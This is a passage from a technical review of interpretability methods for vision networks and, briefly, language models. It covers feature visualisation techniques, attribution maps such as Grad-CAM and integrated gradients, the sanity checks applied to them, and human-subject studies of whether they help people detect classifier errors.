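Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the method on small networks trained on handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels and on 12 × 12 patches of photographs. They looked for the image of a fixed overall size ρ that most excites a unit:

$$x^* = \arg\max_{\lVert x\rVert=\rho} a(x)$$

They started by giving every pixel a random value between 0 and 1, then used gradient ascent, repeatedly changing all the pixels a little in the direction that raised the activation. After each step they rescaled the pixel values so that the image's overall magnitude matched the average for the training images. Otherwise, the optimiser could often raise the activation just by making the pixel values more extreme. They stopped when the activation was hardly rising.

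The researchers ran this optimisation from nine random starting points per unit and kept the image with the highest activation. To their surprise, most starting points led to roughly the same pattern. They also fed each finished image to the other units and found that it mostly activated the unit it was made for. But with photographic patches of 20 × 20 pixels, the starting points no longer led to a single pattern.

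Even this simple method involved judging images by their appearance. Erhan and colleagues tried keeping the pixel values between 0 and 1 throughout, as in real digit images, but dropped the restriction because it "produced worse results". They said they had no objective measure for comparing their visualisation methods.

On larger networks the plain method mostly fails. The images fill up with extreme pixel values, fine repeating patterns, and copies of a motif with no overall structure. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) calls these "hacks" and tentatively traces the fine patterns to the network's first layer, where the detectors for the coarsest edges were on average about 17 times as active as those for the finest. A later unit combining both may need larger weights on the fine detectors for them to have similar influence.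 The gradient passes back through the same weights, so it would be larger for changes in fine detail.

Their remedy was to follow each step of gradient ascent with a small correction:

$$x \leftarrow r_\theta\!\left(x + \eta\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial x}\right)$$

Here η is the step size and r_θ is an operation that makes the image slightly more regular. They used four such operations: shrinking all pixel values, blurring, zeroing the faintest pixels, and zeroing the pixels that contribute least to the activation. Someone must choose the strength of each, and applying some of them too strongly makes the images less interpretable or stops the optimisation from working.

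The team chose the strengths by trying 300 random combinations, reviewing the resulting images and keeping four that gave different recognisable styles. Because the researchers chose these four for how their images looked, the procedure doesn't show that they describe the network better than the other 296.

### The recipe of 2017

In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert combined two techniques. The first shifts, rotates and resizes the image slightly at random before every step. A fine pattern that excites the unit only when it lines up exactly with the network's grid stops working when the image moves, but a larger shape still excites the unit. Mordvintsev and others had already introduced random shifts in 2015. The second technique, probably the article's main technical contribution, describes the image as a sum of waves instead of a grid of pixels and scales the waves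 so that coarse and fine ones have equal energy. The optimiser can still produce fine detail, but only if the gradient consistently pushes towards it. Blurring is cruder because it removes real edges along with the noise.

| Setting | Value used | Grounds for the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Target for a class | The class score before the network converts scores to probabilities | Gave images of better visual quality |
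| Description of the image | Scaled waves, with correlations between colours removed | Images seemed "a lot better", though a fair comparison was difficult |
| Random shifts | Up to 16 pixels, then up to 8 more | Suppress noise |
| Random resizing | Between 95% and 105% | Suppresses noise |
| Random rotation | Up to 5 degrees either way | Suppresses noise |
| Length of the run | 2,560 steps at a learning rate of 0.05 | The images were still improving, so someone had to decide when to stop |

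A stronger constraint is a learned image prior, a second model of what real images look like. One version uses a generator, a network trained to turn a list of numbers into a realistic picture. The optimiser adjusts the list instead of the pixels, so every candidate is an image the generator can produce. This gives the most photorealistic results, but makes it hard to tell what came from the network under study and what came from the generator.

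Researchers still have to choose which images to print. Yosinski and colleagues hand-picked the examples in their main figure for diversity and interpretability, but also published one image for every channel in the five convolutional layers. *Convolutional Neural Networks Do Work with Pre-Defined Filters* (2024) uses hand-picked visualisations to compare ordinary networks with ones whose filters are fixed in advance. It reports that the images from the fixed-filter networks look more convincing, and that a search through many images from the ordinary network found none as good. Without a count of the images searched, or a judge who didn't know which network each image came from, readers can't tell how much of that difference comes from the networks.

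### Several images for one unit

An optimiser usually returns one extreme image per unit, although the unit may respond to several kinds of input. Random starting points don't reliably solve this, because they may all lead to the same kind. Some researchers have instead started from varied photographs. *Feature Visualization* optimises several images together and adds a diversity term that favours differences between them.

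The term compares the images by their textures. For each image, let h_i(p) be the activation of channel i at position p in some layer. The Gram matrix G records how strongly each pair of channels is active in the same places, and the diversity term C is high when the matrices of different images a and b point in different directions:

$$G_{ij} = \sum_{p} h_i(p)\,h_j(p), \qquad C = -\sum_a\sum_{b\neq a}\frac{\operatorname{vec}(G_a)\cdot\operatorname{vec}(G_b)}{\lVert \operatorname{vec}(G_a)\rVert\,\lVert \operatorname{vec}(G_b)\rVert}$$

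Here vec writes the matrix out as one long list. Because G sums over positions, moving the same texture to another corner hardly changes it, so the optimiser has to find a different texture or object. The researcher must choose the layer, the number of images, and how heavily to weight C against the activation.

For one InceptionV1 neuron, the single optimised image contains eyes and downward curves, which suggests the top of a dog's head. With the diversity term, some images have no eyes and one has upward curves, so fur seems a better label. The photographs that excite the neuron broadly fit that label, and they include a spoon with a colour and texture like dog fur. For another neuron, the varied images show cats, foxes and cars, and a single image could have missed this variety.

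The term can also create variety unrelated to the unit. *Feature Visualization* warns that the pressure to differ can bring in unrelated details, such as eyes, and can separate the images in unnatural ways. Someone who wants footballs in one image and golf balls in another may get mixtures of both. A difference between two images is therefore weak evidence that the unit responds to two separate things until photographs confirm it. Features the images share are more informative, because the optimiser kept them despite a reward for removing them. The curves in the visualisations of the curve detectors remained despite this reward.

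### Causes and constraints

The main argument for synthetic images is that optimisation separates what causes an activation from what merely accompanies the cause. The same argument prompted the tests with partly covered photographs. For a unit that detects dogs' eyes, optimisation should add legs to the image only if legs raise the activation. Erhan and colleagues had already noted that someone looking at top examples must work out what the examples share and which parts of them matter.

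Yosinski and colleagues found a channel whose synthetic images revealed more than its top photographs. The channel responded most strongly to dog faces, and all nine top photographs showed dogs. But it also responded to the flowers in a picture of a cat on a flowered blanket. The synthetic images partly show this second response, while none of the nine photographs contains flowers. This is only one case, and a longer or more varied list of photographs might also have revealed the response to flowers.

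The argument becomes weaker as the images become easier to read. *Feature Visualization* places the methods on a spectrum according to how strongly they constrain the image. Weakly constrained images avoid misleading correlations but have less to do with how the network is used. Stronger constraints make the image look realistic, but it may again include things that merely accompany what activates the unit. For example, a generator trained on photographs of dogs will tend to put an eye in a face, whether or not the unit responds to faces.

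Critics who approach machine vision from visual studies go further, arguing that the unconstrained, noisy image is the closest to what the unit has learned. They say each constraint that makes the image legible also makes it more like the pictures people expect, and so takes it further from how the network represents things. They therefore regard feature visualisations as illustrations that translate the network into human terms, and reject the comparison with photographs of its contents.

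The objection is strongest against learned priors, because a generator can supply a face or a dog by itself. It is weaker against blurring and small rotations, which contain no information about gorillas. If the "gorilla" unit yields a recognisable gorilla under those constraints, the gorilla must have come from the trained network. The noisy image is also arguably not the most faithful one. It may best show what excites the unit most, but the unit never receives such noise in ordinary use, and a constrained image may be a better guide to its usual behaviour.

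An easily interpreted image is poor evidence that there is something special about the unit it was made for. *Feature Visualization* reports that random directions in a network's activations often seem interpretable, though less often than single neurons do. Images of random directions, made with the same settings, would therefore be a useful control.

### How ordinary networks process synthetic images

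Synthetic images usually activate a unit far more strongly than photographs do. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applies feature visualisation to a model that predicts activity in the human brain. An image optimised for the brain's face area produced a predicted response about four times as strong as that to a portrait photograph. The paper cautions that this shows only that the optimiser found an input that raises the predicted response further than photographs can, not that the model treats the image as a face in any everyday sense.

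A network might process such an extreme input quite differently from a photograph. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Don't trust your eyes*, using an ordinary InceptionV1 and visualisations of its last-layer units, each of which represents one known class. They reasoned that if a visualisation of "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate many of the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

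At each layer, they measured how similar two inputs' activations were, using the correlation between the rank orders of the activations. Let s_same be the average similarity between photographs of one class, s_diff the average between photographs of different classes, and s_syn the average between photographs of a class and its visualisation. They put the results on a common scale:

$$\text{score} = \frac{s_{\text{syn}}-s_{\text{diff}}}{s_{\text{same}}-s_{\text{diff}}}$$

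A score of 1 means that the visualisation resembles photographs of its class as much as they resemble each other, and a score of 0 means that it resembles them no more than a photograph of something else does. The scores stayed near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

Geirhos and colleagues accept that a good visualisation could differ from photographs in low-level detail. They are concerned with the middle layers, where researchers have described units for parts of objects and a picture of a cat should have something in common with cats. They conclude that feature visualisations don't explain how networks process natural images.

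The experiment is good evidence that the network processes the two kinds of image differently, but a score of 0 doesn't mean a visualisation has nothing in common with its class. Photographs of cats and aeroplanes share features such as smooth backgrounds and natural lighting simply because they are photographs. A synthetic image of a cat may lack these features but still contain the right ears and fur. Their absence could lower the score by as much as the ears and fur raise it, leaving it near 0.

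The test also covers only one network, one way of making the images, and class units at the end of the network. An early curve detector is only a few layers from the pixels, and researchers have confirmed its behaviour with drawn curves and photographs. A result about class units is not a good reason to dismiss its visualisation, though the same test on early units would be useful.

Geirhos and colleagues also show that someone with access to a network can alter it to produce misleading visualisations while barely changing its behaviour on photographs. They therefore advise outside auditors, such as regulators, not to rely on visualisations of a model they did not train.

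### What the strongest input can guarantee

The same researchers ask what anyone could learn from a perfect visualisation. They treat a unit as a function f that turns an image into a number between 0 and 1. They suppose that the optimiser has found the images with the highest and lowest activation, and that the reader knows both values. They then ask how well the reader can predict f(x) for any new image x.

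One safe strategy needs no understanding of the pictures. The reader always guesses halfway between the lowest and highest values, and is never wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for a general neural network, no way of reading the pictures can guarantee anything better. For any unit f and any method of prediction, there is another possible unit f′ with exactly the same two images and values for which the method is wrong by at least half the range on some input:

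$$\max_x \big|f'(x) - \hat f(x)\big| \;\ge\; \frac{f'_{\max}-f'_{\min}}{2}$$

where f̂ is the reader's prediction. The reader can't even be sure of telling whether a new image lies nearer the top or the bottom of the range.

A small example shows how little the extremes reveal. Take two units that each look at two pixels:

$$f(x_1,x_2) = 0.9\,x_1 + 0.1\,x_2, \qquad f'(x_1,x_2) = 0.1\,x_1 + 0.9\,x_2$$

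Two units that each take two pixels as input could both have their highest activation, 1, when both pixels are white, and their lowest, 0, when both are black. Their visualisations would be identical, but if only the first pixel is white, one unit could give 0.9 and the other 0.1. These units are far simpler than any in a real network.

| What the reader knows about the unit | Can the two images guarantee a useful prediction? |
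|---|---|
| Nothing, or that it belongs to a neural network | No |
| It belongs to a network trained in the usual way, by minimising error on data | No |
| It is made of linear pieces, or never falls as a pixel gets brighter, or is convex | No |
| It changes slowly as the image changes | Only whether the activation is nearer the top or the bottom, and only if the change is slow enough |
| It is linear, apart from a constant, with more than one input | No |
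| It is linear, apart from a constant, with a single input | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes |

The fourth row is the most relevant to practice. Suppose that moving an image by a distance r can change the activation by at most Lr. The strongest image has an activation of 1, so the activation is guaranteed to stay above 0.5 only within a distance of 1/(2L) from that image. If a change of length 5 can take the unit from its minimum to its maximum, L is at least 0.2 and the guarantee extends to a distance of at most 2.5. By comparison, two 224-by-224 colour images of random noise, with values between 0 and 1, are about 158 apart. The guarantee would therefore cover hardly any image that a reader might ask about.

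These worst-case results mean that a reader's predictions can't be guaranteed, but they may still be right most of the time on photographs. People did better than chance with synthetic images in several of the reader experiments, which is consistent with the theorem. The proof also applies to photographs, since knowing the strongest one in a dataset gives no guarantee about the others. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that researchers either stop searching for the strongest input or build networks that are simple enough in known ways, for example closer to linear, for the extremes to be informative.

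### Methods for larger networks

The 2017 recipe works less well on more recent networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), Fel, Boissin and colleagues used the recipe to make ten images for each of 1,000 classes in a vision transformer, a newer type of image network. On average, the images had much more of their energy in fine detail than photographs do. Adding more random transformations did not fix this problem, which they did not find in older networks such as VGG.

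Their method, MACO, uses the fact that each wave in an image has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests lie. MACO fixes the magnitudes r at their average over a large set of photographs and lets the optimiser change only the phases φ:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_\varphi\; \mathbb{E}_\tau\Big[a\big(\tau(\mathcal F^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi}))\big)\Big]$$

Here 𝓕⁻¹ turns the waves back into pixels and τ is a random crop with added noise. MACO has no penalty strength to tune and requires only these two kinds of random change. It also records which parts of the image had the largest gradients during optimisation and makes the rest transparent, so that readers don't interpret areas that hardly mattered.

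MACO is an improvement because it removes several opportunities to adjust a picture until it looks right. Human vision still influences the method, because Fel and colleagues chose to fix the magnitudes partly on evidence that people recognise objects mainly by phase. They avoided learned priors because nobody can tell the generator's contribution to an image from the network's.

Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, gave up looking for the strongest input. They choose a set of reference photographs and optimise an image until its activations have a similar distribution to theirs. For each channel in a few chosen layers, they sort the activations at the n positions of the synthetic image from lowest to highest, z₍₁₎ to z₍ₙ₎. They do the same for the references, averaging over the photographs to get z′₍₁₎ to z′₍ₙ₎, and then minimise

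$$\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\big(z_{(k)} - z'_{(k)}\big)^2$$

Suppose a channel responds to eyes and the references usually contain two. A synthetic image covered with twenty eyes would have too many high values near the end of its sorted list, so the optimiser would remove most of the eyes. Sorting discards positions, so the two remaining eyes could be anywhere in the image.

The references for a class unit are random photographs of the class. For a unit inside the network, they are the image patches that activate it most, so the synthetic image has many of the same faults as a list of top-activating examples. If the strongest patches all show bridges, the optimiser is unlikely to draw the ferries that activate the unit more weakly. The image can also include things that merely appear alongside whatever activates the unit. Görgün and colleagues try to prevent this by weighting each activation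 by its estimated relevance to the unit, so that grass behind an animal's ear counts for little. How well this works depends on how good those estimates are.

### Synthetic text

Gradient ascent is harder to apply to language models because text, unlike the brightness of an image, can't change by small steps. For example, there is no word halfway between "bridge" and "ferry". An optimiser can adjust the list of numbers that represents a token in the model, but the result will usually match no token. Trying every text is also impractical, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens.

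Researchers can use the gradient to estimate which replacement would help. If e_old and e_new are the vectors for the present token and a candidate, the change in activation is roughly

$$\Delta a \approx (e_{\text{new}}-e_{\text{old}})\cdot\frac{\partial a}{\partial e_{\text{old}}}$$

They can then try the most promising replacements and keep any that work. The estimate is unreliable for large changes. The procedure also does nothing to favour readable text, so it can produce strings as meaningless as the noise in unconstrained images.

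The alternative is to train a model to write the text, as in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*. For 69% of the features tested in that paper, however, searching a large corpus worked at least as well. As with an image generator, it can be unclear which details of the output the feature responds to. A generated paragraph about a bridge may mention fog and tourists because the feature responds to them, or because paragraphs about bridges often mention them. Researchers can investigate this by replacing one phrase at a time and measuring the activation again, which is much easier with text than with parts of a blurry image.

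### Checks on a synthetic image

One simple check for a class unit is whether the network itself assigns the image to that class. Görgün and colleagues ran it on several methods and also showed the images to CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text. The results for ResNet-50 were:

| Images | ResNet-50 gives the intended class | CLIP gives the intended class |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 recipe | 21% | 7% |
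| MACO | 29% | 13% |
| DeepInversion, an earlier method that also uses statistics of real data | 100% | 30% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 67% |
| Photographs that ResNet-50 classifies correctly | – | 69% |

The low figures in the second column are surprising, because the 2017 recipe and MACO both work by raising the score of the intended class. Görgün and colleagues attribute them to irrelevant features in the images that raise the scores of other classes. An image that fails this check is doubtful evidence of what the network has learned about the class. The DeepInversion results show that passing isn't enough to make an image recognisable to a human reader, since CLIP recognised fewer than a third of the method's images.

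The CLIP score has the opposite weakness, since a method that ignored the network and returned a stored photograph of the right class would do about as well as VITAL. Fel and colleagues similarly left methods with learned priors out of their comparison, because a prior that forces images to look natural will always do well on measures of realism. Such scores can measure whether an image is legible, but not whether it came from the unit.

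Görgün and colleagues also asked 58 people to judge the images, and VITAL did best on every task. In one task, participants rated how closely the image for an inner unit resembled photographs that strongly activate it, which favoured VITAL because it starts from such photographs. In a fairer task, participants described an image of a class in their own words, without any hint. On a measure of similarity in meaning to the true class name, the median score for VITAL's descriptions was more than 0.2 higher than for the other methods.

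Comparing synthetic images with natural examples can also reveal errors. *Probing the Probes* (2025) makes this comparison for directions that researchers had fitted to six named concepts, including "boat" and "horse". The synthetic images exaggerated features related to the concepts and agreed with the natural examples, which the paper takes as a sign of "a degree of alignment". People see a horse in an image more easily when they know it is supposed to show one, so the comparison would be stronger if the judges had to match unlabelled images to the concepts.

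The layer-by-layer comparison by Geirhos and colleagues is the most direct test of whether a network processes a synthetic image like a natural one, and they recommend it for every new method. Passing it is necessary but not sufficient, because two inputs can activate similar units for different reasons. The test is also less informative for methods that optimise for something similar. VITAL makes an image's activations resemble those of real photographs in several layers, so a good score in those layers would partly result from the optimisation. A fairer test would use layers that the optimiser did not use and photographs that were not among the references.

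Geirhos and colleagues advise researchers to use feature visualisations to explore a network, not to confirm a hypothesis, and always to combine them with other evidence, such as dataset examples. The researchers who studied the fur detector set a good example. The varied synthetic images suggested a broader label, which they then checked against photographs that could have shown it was wrong.

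## Whether the choice of attribution map changes the conclusion

Researchers can compute an attribution map in many ways, and the maps for a single photograph may look quite different. Someone who tries several methods and prints the most convincing map has curated the display, even if they chose the photograph at random.

### Four kinds of map

Let S(x) be the network's score for a class on image x. The simplest of the four maps, used by Simonyan and colleagues, shows the gradient of S at each pixel.

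Integrated gradients compares the image with a baseline x̄, usually a black image, which stands for the absence of evidence. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the image, averages each pixel's gradient along the way and multiplies it by the pixel's total change:

$$E_i(x) = (x_i-\bar x_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S\big(\bar x+\alpha(x-\bar x)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The values add up to S(x) − S(x̄), so the map divides the whole difference in score among the pixels.

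Grad-CAM works on the network's last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. Let A^k_ij be the activation of channel k at position (i, j), and Z the number of positions. Each channel gets a weight, its average gradient, and the map adds up the weighted channels:

$$\alpha_k = \frac1Z\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad E_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

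The ReLU keeps only positions that count in favour of the class. The map is no finer than the layer's grid, which may be as coarse as 7 × 7, so researchers stretch it to fit the photograph.

To make an occlusion map, the researcher covers one patch of the image with grey or a blur, records how far the score falls, and repeats this across the image. The method doesn't use gradients.

Attribution maps can differ even when each is computed correctly. Suppose a simple network takes the brightness of two patches, x₁ and x₂, each from 0 for black to 1 for white, and outputs the score S = min(x₁ + x₂, 1). In the image to be explained, both patches are white, though one white patch would have been enough for the full score.

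| Map | First patch | Second patch |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients, white baseline | 0 | 0 |
| Occlusion in black, one patch at a time | 0 | 0 |
| Occlusion in black, both patches together | 1 for the pair | |

Grad-CAM would also be blank if its layer held just these two values, because it starts from the gradient as well. A reader would conclude from the second row that the patches matter equally, and from most of the other rows that neither matters.

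### The presenter's choices

Besides the method and its baseline, or the size of the covering patch, the presenter decides how much to smooth the map. A popular technique, SmoothGrad, averages the maps of N copies of the image with random noise g added:

$$E_{\text{sg}}(x)=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}E(x+g_n)$$

When a map is smoothed by averaging over noisy copies of the input, stronger noise or more copies will usually make it look less speckled. The presenter also picks a colour scale. One common scale shows only the size of each value, while another uses different colours for evidence for and against the class. Four methods, three amounts of smoothing and two colour scales already give 24 pictures of one prediction.

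Finally, researchers choose which inputs to show. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, chose their example by a stated rule. Among X-rays on which the network had correctly reported a finding that a radiologist had also marked, they took the one whose Grad-CAM map was closest to the median for all correct reports in how much it concentrated on the chest. The example is typical only by that measure, but readers know that it was not chosen for its appearance.

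### Maps of randomised networks

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran the best-known test of attribution methods in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, reasoning that a map which stays the same after this can't reveal anything the network has learned. They randomised 17 blocks of layers in the image classifier Inception v3, one after another from the output, and compared each new map with the original.

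The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially when the network's weights were randomised. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, hardly changed even when every weight was random. These maps look crisp and convincing, but they closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp transitions in a picture without using the network.

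For integrated gradients, the result depended on whether the colour scale showed the sign of each value. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks were randomised, and the absolute values still correlated with the original ones. But so many signs changed that the correlation between signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the first layers were randomised. The outline survives because the formula multiplies by x − x̄, the difference between the input and the baseline. With a black baseline, black pixels get zero and bright ones tend to get large absolute values, whatever the weights are.

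Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. Integrated gradients maps still showed the shape of the input, and an analyst could easily have mistaken one for a genuine explanation.

Later papers dispute what a failure means. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that in a picture of a single handwritten digit, the digit is the only thing to highlight. A random network and a trained one might both respond to it, in which case a good method would give similar maps for both. They built tasks in which only part of the image matters. In one, each image held two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the network had to name the object from the first of two groups. Guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs for a random network but only the espresso for the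 trained one.

So the method depends on the weights in at least some cases. But for ordinary photographs of one centred object, a reader still couldn't tell from the map whether the network had learned anything.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raise two further problems. One is that noise gets an excellent score. A common measure of similarity between two maps A and B contains the factor

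$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C}$$

where σ_AB is their covariance, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If a method returned fresh random noise each time, σ_AB would be about zero and so would the similarity. The method would appear highly sensitive to the weights while revealing nothing about them. Gradient maps are noisy, which may be part of the reason they do well.

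The other problem is that randomising the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues also found that guided backpropagation was better than gradients or integrated gradients at identifying regions whose blurring changes the prediction. The randomisation test is therefore useful for detecting a method that produces the same map for every network, but it is a poor basis for ranking methods that do respond to the weights.

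### How often methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Most paid little attention to the exact values, which aren't comparable between methods, and looked instead at the top five to ten features, their order and their signs.

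The researchers turned these concerns into measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common:

$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|\,T_a\cap T_b\,|}{k}$$

where T_a and T_b are the two lists. Suppose two methods explain why a bank's model refused a loan, and their top-five lists share only the loan amount and the account balance. Feature agreement is 2/5, or 0.4. Now suppose that the loan amount is second on both lists but with opposite signs, while the balance has the same sign but is first on one list and third on the other. Rank agreement, which counts shared features in the same position, is 0.2. Sign agreement is also 0.2, and the share of features that match in both respects is 0.

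Whether a feature agreement of 0.4 is low depends on the number of features. With 20 features, two random top-five lists would share 1.25 features on average, and would share two or more about 37% of the time, so 0.4 (two shared features out of five) is hardly better than chance. With seven features, two top-five lists must share at least three, and random lists would have an average agreement of 0.71. One of the study's main datasets, on criminal defendants, has seven features, which may be why feature agreement there was higher than most of the other measures.

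For images, how much the methods agreed depended on whether the features were regions or pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP, which score whole regions, had a feature agreement of 0.95. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, compared pixel by pixel, had a rank correlation of 0.001. Two speckled maps with a correlation this low can still favour the same region, because they may order its pixels quite differently.

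In an online study, 25 people compared pairs of explanations and said which they would rely on when the two disagreed. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recently it was published, and another third were that one explanation better matched their intuition. Fourteen participants had met such disagreements in their own work. Of these, seven used personal rules, such as picking a favourite method, five had no way to settle the disagreement, and only two suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful to the model. The sample is small, but these habits are worrying because a user who keeps the explanation that fits their intuition will seldom discover that the model works in an unexpected way.

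*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model itself so that explanation methods agree more. This would spare users a difficult choice between methods, but two methods can agree and both be wrong.

### What people learned from maps

The main experiments with human readers date from 2021 and 2022 and gave mixed results. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies with 50 people each. In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. With Grad-CAM maps of bird photographs, participants accepted 72.4% of the correct predictions but also 67.2% of the wrong ones.

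Such judgements are of little use for catching errors. If a classifier is right 80% of the time, 81% of the predictions these readers accept will be right, but so will 77% of the ones they reject.

In the other task, participants saw maps for four possible classes, with the names hidden, and chose the class they thought was correct. They chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the classifier had been right, but only 26.4% of the time when it had been wrong, compared with 25% for guessing. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE for asking people to rate vague qualities on fine scales, but that criticism is about a different kind of explanation and hardly applies to a choice between four options.

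Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested whether maps teach people to predict a classifier. Participants studied images with the classifier's answers, and most also saw one kind of attribution map. They then predicted its answers on new images without any map. The study had 1,150 participants and three tasks:

- telling huskies from wolves, where the classifier relied on the background
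- telling apart two families of leaves that differ in fine details
- predicting when a classifier would confuse two species of fox

The table gives accuracy relative to people who saw no maps, so 1 means no benefit.

| Map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
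| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |

The choice of map mattered for the huskies, where gradient maps gave no significant benefit but Grad-CAM raised accuracy from about 62% to 82%. A coarse map may be enough to draw attention to snow, whereas leaf veins need finer detail. But the scores for leaves are too close to establish that a different map works best for them.

No attribution map helped with the two fox species. Colin and colleagues suggest that a map shows which part of an image influenced the classifier but not what the classifier detected there. If the map highlights the ears of both species, the reader still doesn't know which ear shape the classifier associates with which species.

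In the husky experiment, people could spot the cue once they saw where to look. For *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some classifiers relied on a spurious cue that the researchers had planted in the training images. The researchers warned participants about such cues in half the conditions. The table shows median ratings.

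| What participants saw | Sound classifier, no warning | Faulty classifier, no warning | Sound classifier, warning | Faulty classifier, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

People with SmoothGrad maps were less keen on the faulty classifier but didn't reject it, even after a warning. Only those who had both a warning and the concept scores rated it below the midpoint. A one-point difference is weak evidence, since people who had a warning but no explanation preferred the faulty classifier by the same margin.

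The researchers also compared maps automatically, using hand X-rays with a hospital's tag pasted on. They scored each map's similarity to one highlighting only the tag, where 1 means identical. Maps from classifiers that relied on the tag scored between 0.65 and 0.81, but maps from classifiers that ignored it still scored between 0.46 and 0.61. A highlighted tag is therefore a reason to test the classifier without the tag, but it doesn't prove that the classifier uses it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanations may be effective for finding unknown cues.

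### Recent evidence on detecting errors

There is little evidence from 2025 or 2026 on whether maps help people catch more errors, because recent user studies tend to measure other things. In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 people tried to identify which object in an image a map was meant to explain. For *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether maps gave enough information and made them trust the classifier. In *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026), participants ranked seven methods' maps of the same artwork. Trust and preference are poor measures of whether people detect errors, since people in the HIVE studies readily accepted wrong predictions.

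The X-ray study by Chapagai and colleagues tests error detection directly, though with a program in place of readers. They trained two networks on X-rays from one American hospital and tested them there and at hospitals elsewhere in the United States and in Vietnam, with 303,768 decisions per network. Between 47% and 66% of the findings that the networks reported were false alarms. For each map, the researchers calculated

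$$E = \frac{\text{share of the attribution inside the chest region}}{\text{share of the image that the region covers}}$$

so a map with 80% of its attribution in a region covering half the image scores 1.6. If false alarms came from looking in the wrong place, they should have had lower scores.

The map scores mostly didn't distinguish false alarms from correct reports. One can measure a warning signal by how often a random correct report scores higher than a random false alarm, where 50% is chance. At the original hospital, Grad-CAM scores for one network, DenseNet-121, were higher for the correct report 48% of the time. The network's confidence, measured as the distance between its output and the threshold for reporting a finding, was higher for the correct report 65% of the time. Adding the map score to a detector that already used confidence didn't usefully improve it at any site. In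 Vietnam it made the detector for DenseNet-121 worse, because false alarms had slightly more concentrated maps than correct reports at the original hospital but less concentrated ones in Vietnam.

The maps had passed the randomisation test, so they did depend on what the networks had learned. But the total of such a map may add nothing to the score. In many networks the last step averages each channel over all positions and takes a weighted sum:

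$$S = b+\sum_k w_k\,\frac1Z\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij}$$

Grad-CAM's weight α_k is then w_k/Z, and before the ReLU the map's values add up to exactly S − b, so the map only spreads the score over the image. The layout of those values didn't help to identify the false alarms, even though for reported findings it was almost unrelated to the network's confidence and so could have added information.

A single number can't represent everything a radiologist might notice, such as a bright patch over the wrong lung or over a medical tube. The result rules out one simple use of the maps and leaves open whether experts could use them in other ways. However, Chapagai and colleagues cite a randomised study of clinicians in which explanations failed to offset the harm done by a biased model.

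### Submodular pick

Readers can learn about a spurious cue only if they see maps of inputs that contain it. In 2016, Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced LIME, which hides random parts of an input, records how the output changes and fits a simple linear model to the results. They also proposed submodular pick, a rule for choosing which inputs to show when a person has time to look at only a limited number of explanations.

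Let W_ij be the size of feature j's weight in the explanation of input i. The rule gives each feature an overall importance I_j and looks for the set V of at most B inputs whose explanations cover the most importance:

$$I_j=\sqrt{\sum_i W_{ij}}, \qquad c(V)=\sum_{j\,:\,W_{ij}>0\text{ for some }i\in V} I_j$$

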